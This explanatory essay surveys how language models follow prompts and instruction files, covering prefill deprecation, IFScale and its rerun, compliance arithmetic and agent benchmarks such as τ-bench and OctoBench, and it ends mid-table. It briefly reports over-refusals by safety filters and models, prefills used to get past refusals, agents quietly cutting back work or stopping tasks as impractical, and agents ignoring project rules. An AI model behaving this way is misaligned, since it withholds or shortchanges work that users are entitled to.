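Developers could once control an answer more forcefully by writing its beginning, known as a prefill. If a program needed JSON, the developer could start the model's answer with an opening brace, and the model would nearly always continue with JSON because little else plausibly follows a brace. A prefill such as "Here is the requested summary:" prevented a chatty introduction for the same reason. Some developers also used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals or resume interrupted answers.

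Beginning with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's interface returns an error if a request ends with a partly written answer, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic says models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are unnecessary. To skip an introduction, it still suggests prompt text, telling the model to respond "directly without preamble". To resume an interrupted answer, the developer quotes the end of it in a new user message and asks Claude to continue. For JSON, Anthropic offers a separate feature that constrains the output.

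A request that uses an old prompt with a prefill therefore fails outright on a newer Claude model, and someone has to rewrite the prompt.

### From wording to settings

Developers can now control three things outside the prompt that they used to control mainly with wording.

| Aim | Older method | Setting | What the prompt can still specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less reasoning | "Think step by step" | Effort | When the agent has enough evidence to stop |
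| A shorter or longer answer | "Be concise" | Verbosity, in OpenAI's interface | A word limit or the intended reader |
| A fixed output format | A description, an example or a prefill | Structured outputs | What information the answer needs |

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the harness sends the effort level to the model alongside the prompt, and the setting works because Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level. With structured outputs, the developer supplies a *schema*, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain and their data types. OpenAI's *Model guidance* advises developers to use structured outputs instead of describing the schema in the prompt, because they check the format automatically and are more accurate.

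In its own tests, Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking when the effort level was medium or higher. Anthropic tells developers to lower the effort level instead. On some other Claude models, a sentence in the prompt does reduce how often the model thinks.

In other cases, changing the prompt works better than changing the effort setting. Claude Opus 5 tends to write long answers, and lowering its effort doesn't reliably shorten them, so Anthropic recommends asking for concise ones. OpenAI warns that more effort can lead GPT-5.5 to search needlessly and give worse answers if the prompt's instructions conflict or don't make clear when to stop.

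### Improvements from the model and from the user

When results improve after an upgrade, the new model may account for only part of the gain, because people also learn to write different prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each person saw a picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by prompting an image generator, with a bonus for the best results. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which.

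People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, the new model alone produced about half of that gain. The other half came from the prompts that DALL-E 3's users had written, which were 24% longer and just as dense in descriptive words. Those prompts gave no significant advantage on DALL-E 2, which couldn't use the extra detail.

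A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, as the product did by default. The rewriting was meant to produce a good picture rather than the particular one the users wanted. It erased 58% of the gain from the better model, often by adding details that the target picture didn't contain.

The experiment took place in December 2023, the total improvement was modest (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and image generators aren't agents. There seems to be no comparable study of people moving between coding agents. Still, the result shows that a better model doesn't necessarily make the user's wording less important, since detail that had no effect with DALL-E 2 improved the results with DALL-E 3.

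Adapting a prompt to current language models often means deleting text. OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for", starting with the smallest prompt that meets the product's requirements instead of carrying over every old instruction. It recommends describing the desired result and leaving out the steps unless the exact steps matter. Developers then adjust the prompt and settings against representative examples of the work. A team that keeps its old prompt may get some benefit from the new model, but it won't know how much more it could get until it tests a different prompt.

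## The IFScale test of how many instructions a model can follow

IFScale tests how many instructions a language model can follow in one response. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 20 models, the best of which followed 68.9% of 500 instructions. Less than a year later, newer models followed all 500. But every instruction in the test is simply to include a given word. When instructions are more varied, these newer models often miss at least one, even with fewer than ten to follow.

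### A business report with 500 required words

Each prompt is a request for a business report, with a list of words the report must contain, in lines such as "Include the exact word: 'customer'." The lists run from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. The words come from American companies' annual filings and range from "debt" and "solar" to "electromyography". Each model wrote five reports for each list length.

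A program then searches the report for each word to calculate the score, called the adherence rate. "Customers" doesn't count as "customer", and the prompt states this. The prompt also includes an instruction not to print the list in the report, which would be the easiest way to pass. When a report contained such a list, or another model judged the report incoherent, the researchers had the model try again.

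### Three shapes of decline

Nearly every model did well with ten words. The table shows five models' adherence rates, in percent, as the list grew.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
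| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 show *threshold decay*. They stay nearly perfect through 150 words or more, then their scores fall and vary more from run to run. GPT-4.1 shows *linear decay*, a steady decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows *exponential decay*, a steep early fall that levels off at a low score.

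Although Haiku's rates fell with longer lists, multiplying them by the list lengths shows that it included 39 words from a list of 50, 43 from a list of 100 and 43 from a list of 500. Haiku seems to have written much the same report each time, with room for about 40 of the words. Generating it took about 11 seconds whether the list had 50 words or 500.

With 500 required words, o3 scored 51.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.8% at high effort. But a report with 250 required words took 220 seconds at high effort, compared with 66 seconds at medium. Unlike most models' reports, o3's became less coherent as the list of required words grew. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

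### Missing words and the order of the list

A model could fail an instruction by leaving out the required word or by using a variant, such as "strategic" for "strategy". With short lists, many models made both errors about equally often. With lists of 500 words, omissions outnumbered variants in every model, by 4 to 1 for Claude Opus 4 with thinking on and by 35 to 1 for Llama 4 Scout. Omissions are harder for a developer to notice because the output contains no trace of the missed instruction.

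To see whether order mattered, the researchers compared error rates in the last third of each list with those in the first third. Most models showed the strongest bias toward early words at around 150 to 200 instructions. Above 300 the bias shrank, as the models began to miss words everywhere in the list. The researchers suggest that putting important instructions first may help, but less so in extremely long lists.

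This ratio is unreliable when a model makes few errors. Claude Opus 4 missed about 27 words in total across five reports that each had to include 100 listed words, and it missed more from the first third of the list than from the last. When the list had 250 words, it missed more from the last third than from the first.

Later studies disagree on how an instruction's position affects whether models follow it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed early instructions more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found almost no relation between position and success in a test with up to twelve varied instructions in random order. Developers will have to test whether moving a line to the top helps with the model they use.

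### Arize's rerun on 2026 models

Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring and testing AI applications, reran IFScale for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The author had heard conference speaker Dexter Horthy say that models have trouble with more than 150 to 200 instructions, traced the figure to IFScale, and wondered if it was still true.

Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a month before their retirement. The results were within 3 percentage points of the originals for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the newer models' perfect scores at 500 words. Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the newer models' limits.

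| Model | Words included | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to miss words near 750; just over half at 2,000 | Left words out, like the older models |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 | Left words out; a safety filter also blocked many requests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000, then erratic | Used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
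| GPT-5.5 | About 99% up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 | Stopped partway through and said the task was impractical |

Arize thinks some of these failures happened because Claude's safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", not because the model lost track of instructions. Such combinations become more likely in a longer list. Removing suspicious words reduced the problem, but Arize still had to retry many requests.

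GPT-5.5's response was also partly justified. If every third word of a report comes from the list, a report with 5,000 required words is 15,000 words long, or about 20,000 tokens. At that length, the test partly measures how much a model can and will write. An unfinished report is also harder for a developer to handle than an error message, because someone has to read the report to find out that it is unfinished.

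Arize concludes that the number of instructions a model can follow rose from 200 or 300 to about 2,000 in a year. The improvement at 500 words is well supported, since the old and new models had the same task. The results for longer lists are less certain because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs, compared with 250 to GPT-4.1. A single unfinished report could account for much of GPT-5.5's dip at 4,000. DeepSeek's limit of 750 is well short of a tenfold improvement.

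Arize planned a formal paper, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models. In October, the literature review in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) still gave 68% as the best IFScale result.

### The chance of following every instruction

Adherence of 99% with 5,000 instructions means 50 words are missing. A business report can do without a few words, but a coding agent that follows every instruction except "Never call pytest directly" may spend an hour investigating failures that have nothing to do with the code.

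When every instruction matters, the relevant measure is *full compliance*, the share of responses that satisfy all of them. If a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it follows all *N* is *p* to the power *N*.

| Chance of following each instruction | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
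| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

For an even chance that a model follows all *N* instructions, its failure rate per instruction can be at most about 0.7 divided by *N*. That is 7% with ten instructions but only 0.14% with 500. In the booking service, an agent that followed each of the nine instructions in AGENTS.md 99% of the time would break at least one in about 9% of tasks.

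The calculation also assumes that each instruction applies once. "Store all times in UTC" may apply to a dozen lines of code, and the model can fail on any of them. Kutomanov measured this effect in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, using rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

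### Measured rates of full compliance

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this arithmetic predicts real results, using a test called ManyIFEval. The test adds one to ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The instructions vary more than IFScale's. One prompt asks for exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words, at least six uses of the letter *m*, and two placeholders in square brackets, and forbids the words "reason" and "review". The researchers chose only combinations that a response could satisfy, and a program checked whether the response followed each instruction.

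The models are now old, but the study clearly shows how the two measures relate. The last column is the ten-instruction adherence rate raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Adherence, one instruction | Adherence, ten instructions | Full compliance, ten instructions | Calculated full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
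| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |

The calculation is accurate only when the success rates come from prompts that have the full number of instructions. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone, which implies that it would follow all ten instructions in a prompt 54% of the time, but it did so only 21% of the time. Harada and colleagues did the same calculation more carefully, using a separate rate for each type of instruction. With ten instructions, their estimates were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used rates measured in isolation, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured with all ten present.

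Adding instructions therefore makes a model less likely to follow all of them, both because there are more to fail and because the model becomes less likely to follow each one. A developer who tests the lines of an instruction file one at a time will overestimate how reliably the model will follow them together.

The results also depend on the method of checking. As a grader, GPT-4o passed 66% of responses to prompts with ten instructions, three times as many as the program did.

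Newer models show the same two losses. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models by asking for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concerned the essay's structure, such as its word count and exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. It never followed all the rules in 160 attempts with 80 rules.

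The results for ten rules imply that Sonnet 5 followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. If that rate had held, the model would have followed all 80 rules in 60% of essays. The word limit may have caused some of the fall, since more required words had to fit into a short essay. None of the other four models followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of essays.

These results are compatible with Arize's because Eliav counted perfect responses, whereas Arize counted included words. A response that misses two of 80 rules scores zero on Eliav's measure and 97.5% on Arize's.

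### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that failures are independent. Vasileva tested this on 15 models, including the four newer ones in Arize's rerun, with prompts that combined up to twelve instructions drawn from 36 types. Failures were nearly independent. The average pair of instructions scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together.

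Even a weak relation between failures can affect how often a model follows every instruction, though. With six instructions, GPT-5.5 followed each about 86% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six in about 40% of responses, but it did so in at least 50%. Its failures were somewhat concentrated in the same responses, which left more responses with no failures.

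**Failures of the whole response** are one cause of this. A model breaks nearly every instruction at once when it refuses or runs out of tokens before starting its answer. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible prompts were refusals. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. A developer who saw only the lower score might have shortened the prompt instead of raising the limit.

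Instructions that depend on the same feature also tend to fail together. If one instruction requires five sentences and another requires the sentences' first letters to spell "DREAM", a response with four sentences fails both.

**Conflicts**, by contrast, make full compliance less likely than the formula predicts, because a model may follow each of two incompatible instructions perfectly when given alone but can never follow both. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions without checking that they were compatible, as can happen in a real prompt. One of the instructions, to output JSON, was incompatible with nine others in the set. In one response, GPT-5-mini obeyed it and so could not follow four others, including instructions to use a Markdown heading and to write entirely in lowercase.

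The researchers also found pairs of instructions that a model could satisfy together but usually didn't, such as exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. They estimated that about 12% of pairs were like this, but the share may be lower, since their uncertainty range was 4.6% to 11.6%. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% and GPT-5-mini 20%, but on many of these prompts no model could have scored 100%.

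Conflicts between instructions are easy to overlook, even in a carefully designed test. Harada and colleagues also tested six style rules for Python code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five were present. The researchers attribute this to the number of instructions. I think a more likely cause is the rule requiring a standard software license notice at the top of the file. In its usual layout, that notice has a line of 78 characters, and turning it into a Python comment adds two more, so the line is no longer under 80.

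**Repeated attempts** aren't independent either. If they were, a model that succeeded 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. Vasileva found that five attempts gave only about two-fifths of the improvement that independence predicts, because a model tended to fail the same prompts each time. Asking a model to check and correct its own response also helped a little, but asking it to plan before writing made no consistent difference.

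### From including words to following rules

Arize treats including a word as a proxy for following an instruction in a skill. It concludes that developers can now write very long, detailed skills, though it acknowledges that the results are evidence for this, not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely ordinary instructions resemble "include this word".

An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to combine with others. The model can use the word anywhere in the report, nothing it writes later can undo that, and one required word rarely prevents the use of another. The instruction always applies, so the model never has to decide whether it is relevant, and success is unambiguous.

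In Vasileva's tests, the 15 models included required words an average of 98% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 80% of the time across all prompts. The rate for writing an exact number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. Compliance fell about twice as fast for instructions about structure as for instructions about words, because the models had to follow the structural ones throughout the response.

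GPT-5.5 shows the difference most clearly. In Arize's test, it included about 99% of 5,000 required words. In Vasileva's, it followed 84% of instructions when given seven and 53% when given twelve. The share of its responses that followed every instruction fell below half at seven instructions.

Seven isn't a general limit for GPT-5.5, however, because many of Vasileva's instructions were puzzles that no project would put in an instruction file, such as avoiding a common letter or making each sentence longer than the last. *SWE-IF* (2025) used coding tasks, which are closer to an agent's work, and still found that most of the leading models it tested, when given three or more instructions, followed all of them less than half the time. The models did better when they received the instructions over several turns and could revise their code.

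Arize gives three examples of the instructions its test is meant to represent: "include a section on Z", "don't use the phrase W", and "if the user says X, do Y". The evidence is good for the first, which is nearly the same as the task tested. It is fairly good for the second, since Vasileva found that models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time across all prompts. IFScale provides little evidence about the third, because none of its instructions are conditional.

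Many of the instructions in an agent's file are of that third kind. In the booking service, "After changing schema.yaml, run make client" applies only once the agent has changed that file, perhaps hours into a session, and "Ask before adding a dependency" requires the agent to notice that it is about to add one. A model could keep track of both instructions among thousands of others and still fail to act on them at the right moment.

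IFScale is therefore better at showing that a model can't follow many instructions than at showing that it can. A model that loses track of 200 words will probably struggle with 200 rules, so the 2025 results were a good reason to keep instruction files short. With the best 2026 models, the number of lines alone is a much weaker reason to do so. A developer deciding whether to add a line now learns more from the kind of instruction, how often it applies and whether it conflicts with the others.

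## Benchmarks built from real agent instructions

The instructions in a real agent's prompt are harder to follow than IFScale's lists of words, even when there are far fewer. Besides conditional rules, the booking service's AGENTS.md has a restriction on tools ("Never call pytest directly") and an exception (convert to local time "only in views/"), and many such rules must hold for the whole session. In a test of coding agents with instructions like these, the best model of late 2025 followed 86% of individual rules but satisfied every rule in only 28% of tasks. Newer models have fewer results, but even Claude Opus 5 broke a simple standing rule in more than a fifth of sessions.

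### AgentIF

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty came from GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and ten came from business software in daily use. For each agent, GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests, which people then rewrote to resemble real ones. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 12 rules, and the longest has 15,630 words.

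The prompts state their rules plainly, under a condition, or through an example for the model to imitate. A program checks what it can, such as a passage's length, and GPT-4o judges the rest, such as tone. A conditional rule counts only if its condition holds. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o grades leniently, so the scores may be somewhat high.

Scores were still low. GPT-4o followed 58% of plain rules, 43% of rules about tools and 35% of conditional rules, but 81% of rules shown by example. All 15 models did worse on conditional rules than on plain ones. No model followed every rule in more than 27% of prompts, and almost none followed every rule in any prompt of over 6,000 words. These models are now old, so the scores don't show how well current models follow rules.

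To find out why conditional rules fail, the researchers took the conditional rules that four of the models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied, and tested the models again. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it had failed to recognize that the condition held. In the other cases it broke the rule again, so the condition was often not the main problem.

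When the models made mistakes with tools, they mostly used a forbidden tool or skipped a required one. Wrong tool names and parameters were less common. About a quarter of the prompts had rules about other rules. Among these, models had the most trouble with rules that told them to follow only one particular rule, perhaps because such a rule seems to contradict the others. An exception can cause the same difficulty, since it contradicts the general rule it limits.

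### Serving customers under a written policy

AgentIF scores a single response, whereas a customer-service agent has to apply its instructions throughout a conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this in two settings, an online shop and an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. One script describes a customer who is in debt, wants to return a water bottle and answers very briefly.

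In one airline task, a customer wants to change a flight. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket, which can't be changed under the policy. The agent has to refuse, then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The tool returns an error if the agent breaks certain rules. The agent has to apply other rules without this check, such as how many bags a passenger must pay for, which depends on membership and cabin class.

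At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a refund amount. This check is quick and objective, but it misses some violations. For example, an agent can pass even if it processes a return without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. The airline score partly reflects errors in the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 had the top score, 80%, on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which uses a later version of the airline tasks. OpenRouter passes users' requests to the companies that host models, and it uses the test to compare those companies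 rather than the models' abilities, so the score is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the policy much larger. Its test, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks and a bank's library of 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. A task requires 19 of these documents on average, and the agent has to find them. It also can't use many of its tools until it finds their names in the library. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

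The best agent, GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the documents, succeeded in 26% of runs. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because even when the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 40%, by Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are from March, so they probably understate what the leading models can do. Artificial Analysis now scores models on a version of the benchmark called τ³-Banking.

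Some failures came from rules that affect each other. In one task, a customer asks the agent to dispute a transaction and request a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the dispute has to be resolved before the agent submits the credit request. Many agents simply did the two things in the order the customer mentioned them. The customer's message contains no hint of the rule, so the agent has to check for it before doing anything.

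Errors of this kind made up about 5% of failures. In another 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim that it could have checked. In one task, a customer says the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents pay her even though the system's last message showed that a dispute was still under review. Inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions were more common, at about 23%. A model sorted the failures, so these shares are approximate.

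### Consistency over repeated runs

A company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, and an average score doesn't show whether it does. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task. The older measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which is useful when someone can check several answers and keep a good one.

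If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimates for a task are:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. A benchmark averages these figures over all its tasks.

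The table compares the rate of success in one run with the rate of success in every run. The last column shows what the every-run rate would be if all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent.

| Test and model | One run | Every run | Every run, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, GPT-4o | 61% | About 25% (8 runs) | 2% |
| τ-Banking with the required documents, Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 27% (4 runs) | 2% |
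| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (3 runs) | 30% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (3 runs) | 31% |

The measured figures are much higher than those in the last column because the models succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, as Vasileva also found. This makes failures easier to find, since a task that fails once in testing will probably fail again.

An average score can still miss important differences in consistency. On CAR-bench, another test of agents, GPT-5.2 scored one point higher than Opus 4.6 in single runs but five points lower when all three runs had to succeed, so a company choosing by the average would pick the less consistent model.

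### Coding agents and project rules

A coding agent can fix a bug and pass all the tests while breaking many of the project's rules. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents did in 217 coding tasks and checked the recordings against every source of instructions, including the system prompt, project files, skills, memory and tool descriptions. Each task had an average of 33 yes-or-no checks, with three models as judges. The agents ran in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses.

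Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the checks, and passed every check in 28% of tasks. The other seven models passed 80% to 84% of the checks, and every check in 10% to 18% of tasks. If Opus 4.5's failures were independent, it would have passed all 33 checks in less than 1% of tasks, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Instructions in skills were a weak point. Opus 4.5 passed every check that came from a skill in 58% of tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1, the second-best model overall, did so in 12%. Results also varied with the harness. Opus 4.5 complied fully in 40% of tasks in Droid but 20% in Kilo, though the tasks may not have been equally hard.

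Ding and colleagues designed their tasks to trigger particular rules, whereas *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary work. The researchers matched the instruction files of 268 projects with 6,541 sets of changes that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made to those projects. A model wrote a script to check each rule whose effects would be visible in the files. Of the 2,053 rules they could check, agents followed 54% every time, 8% some of the time and 37% never.

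If this is right, most violations come from rules that have no effect, and a team could find those rules by checking each one a few times. The split is probably less sharp than it looks, because a quarter of the rules had only one relevant change and so could score only 0% or 100%. But 86% of the rules with at least five relevant changes also scored 0% or 100%, so small samples explain only part of the split.

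The scripts are a more serious problem. The researchers examined 94 of them by hand and found that 29% didn't test the rule correctly. These faulty scripts often treated an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a script fails nearly every change, which makes agents appear never to follow the rule. Other scripts tended to pass changes that had nothing to do with the rule, which makes compliance look better than it is.

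Agents followed rules about how to write the code more often than rules about testing (64% versus 49% on average). Many rules about procedure couldn't be checked from the finished code. For example, the code doesn't show whether the agent followed a clear instruction like "Run the linter" (a program that looks for errors and poor style).

### How an agent breaks a conditional rule

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one line to the end of the instruction files for 86 coding tasks. The conditional version of the line begins "If you add or modify a Python function" and tells the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the function's opening line. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, and a script can easily check for it.

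The researchers tried four wordings and ran each task three times per wording. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every function the agent added or modified had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0 | 71.6 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2 | 35.6 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…") | 70.7 | 17.3 |

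All four versions require the same thing. Even the direct one applies only to functions "you add or modify", which is the same condition stated less prominently. The 14-point gap between the direct and conditional versions on Opus 5 must therefore come from the wording. The gap may be specific to these sentences, since the researchers wrote only one of each kind, but Sonnet 5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also did worse with the conditional version. Gpt-oss-120b and a second open-weight model, both run in a different harness, complied in at most about 20% of sessions with any wording.

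Suppose this rule is in the booking service's AGENTS.md. To fix the calendar, the agent changes one line in an existing function and then writes several new functions.

The agent may not see a one-line change as modifying a function, and so may not recognize that the rule applies. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used almost the same rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard but only 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. That fits this explanation, although the two tasks may differ in many other ways.

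The agent may instead mark the first few functions and then stop. It has shown that it can recognize the condition, and the rule is still in its context window, but the rule no longer influences the model's output enough. In McMillan's sessions, the first omission typically came at the fourth function.

The agent may also break a rule because following it would prevent it from finishing the task. That is unlikely when the rule asks for a harmless comment, but some open-source projects have rules that require an agent to decline to contribute. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Yang, He and Zhou in which four models never complied with such rules, even when the prompt contained the exact text, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the result.

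The fix depends on why the agent broke the rule. More direct wording may help an agent that doesn't notice when the rule applies, and a reminder may help one that stops following it partway through. When the rule gets in the way of the task, a permission setting or another check in code is safer than any wording.

### Adherence as a session grows

McMillan found that each additional function an agent wrote lowered the odds that it would include the comment by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, odds of three to one on the first function would fall to about even by the twentieth. The decline varied greatly by task. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system, but in the dashboard's component files it fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for the sixteenth and later ones.

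By contrast, neither the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference. In these sessions, what the agent had written since reading the file seems to have mattered more than the file's layout. McMillan noticed the decline only after collecting the data and calls for others to replicate it. The sessions were also short, with a median of 14 turns, so they don't show what happens after several hours.

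In OctoBench, most models followed all their instructions less often in sessions with more turns, but Opus 4.5 did about as well in long sessions as in short ones. Harder tasks also take more turns, so length may not be the cause of the decline.

A long context can also make it harder to apply the right rule from the start. In τ-Banking, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 33% of runs when its prompt contained only the documents it needed, which average about 5,000 tokens per task. When the researchers put the whole library in the system prompt, no model succeeded in more than about 12% of runs. Both prompts contained the necessary rules, but the longer one also contained hundreds of similar rules about other cards and accounts. This gives developers with a large body of policy a good reason to load only the relevant parts, as skills do.

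Reminders may help, but the evidence is indirect. Ding and colleagues took OctoBench tasks in which a model had broken some rules, added those rules to the user's request and ran the tasks again. Full compliance rose from 38% to 46% for Opus 4.5 and from 21% to 38% for ChatGLM-4.6. Some of the gain might have come from having another attempt. The reminders also listed exactly the rules that the model had broken, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. No published study seems to have tested repeating the same general reminder at intervals during a long session.

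According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model has "strong instruction retention across long, complex tasks", including runs that last several days. The guide lists this as an improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since Opus 4.5 already held up well in OctoBench's longer sessions. But the guide doesn't distinguish between retaining the main goal and retaining minor rules, and an agent can pursue its goal for days yet stop following a minor rule.

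According to the guide, Fable 5 also occasionally states its next step late in a long session and ends its turn without taking it, or asks for permission it doesn't need. For agents that work unattended, Anthropic suggests adding a system reminder for the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and do any work promised there but not done. In very long sessions, the model sometimes cuts back its work, most often when the harness shows it how many tokens remain, so Anthropic recommends hiding the count where possible.

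Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Fable 5 breaks a standing rule during a multi-day run. A developer who depends on such a rule could measure this with a method similar to McMillan's, choosing a rule that a script can check and recording where in the session the violations begin.

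## Trials of instruction files and skills

In a trial of four coding agents at ETH Zurich, instruction files written by developers raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, while files written by a model lowered it by up to 2 points. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of file clearly raised costs, by about a fifth. Results from trials of skills have varied more, from almost no average gain to a gain of 17 points. Text helps most when it contains something the agent needs for the task and wouldn't have found or thought of by itself.

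### The ETH Zurich trial

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran agents in three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file written by the project's developers, and with a file that a model generated through the harness's own command, such as `/init`. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

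The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of a real bug or missing feature, and a program then runs tests on the agent's changes. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers could only compare using a generated file with using none. To test developer-written files as well, they built a second benchmark, first called AGENTbench and now CTXBENCH. It has 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, averaging 641 words. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them with precise specifications.

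The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Each agent tried each task once per condition.

| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated | CTXBENCH, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
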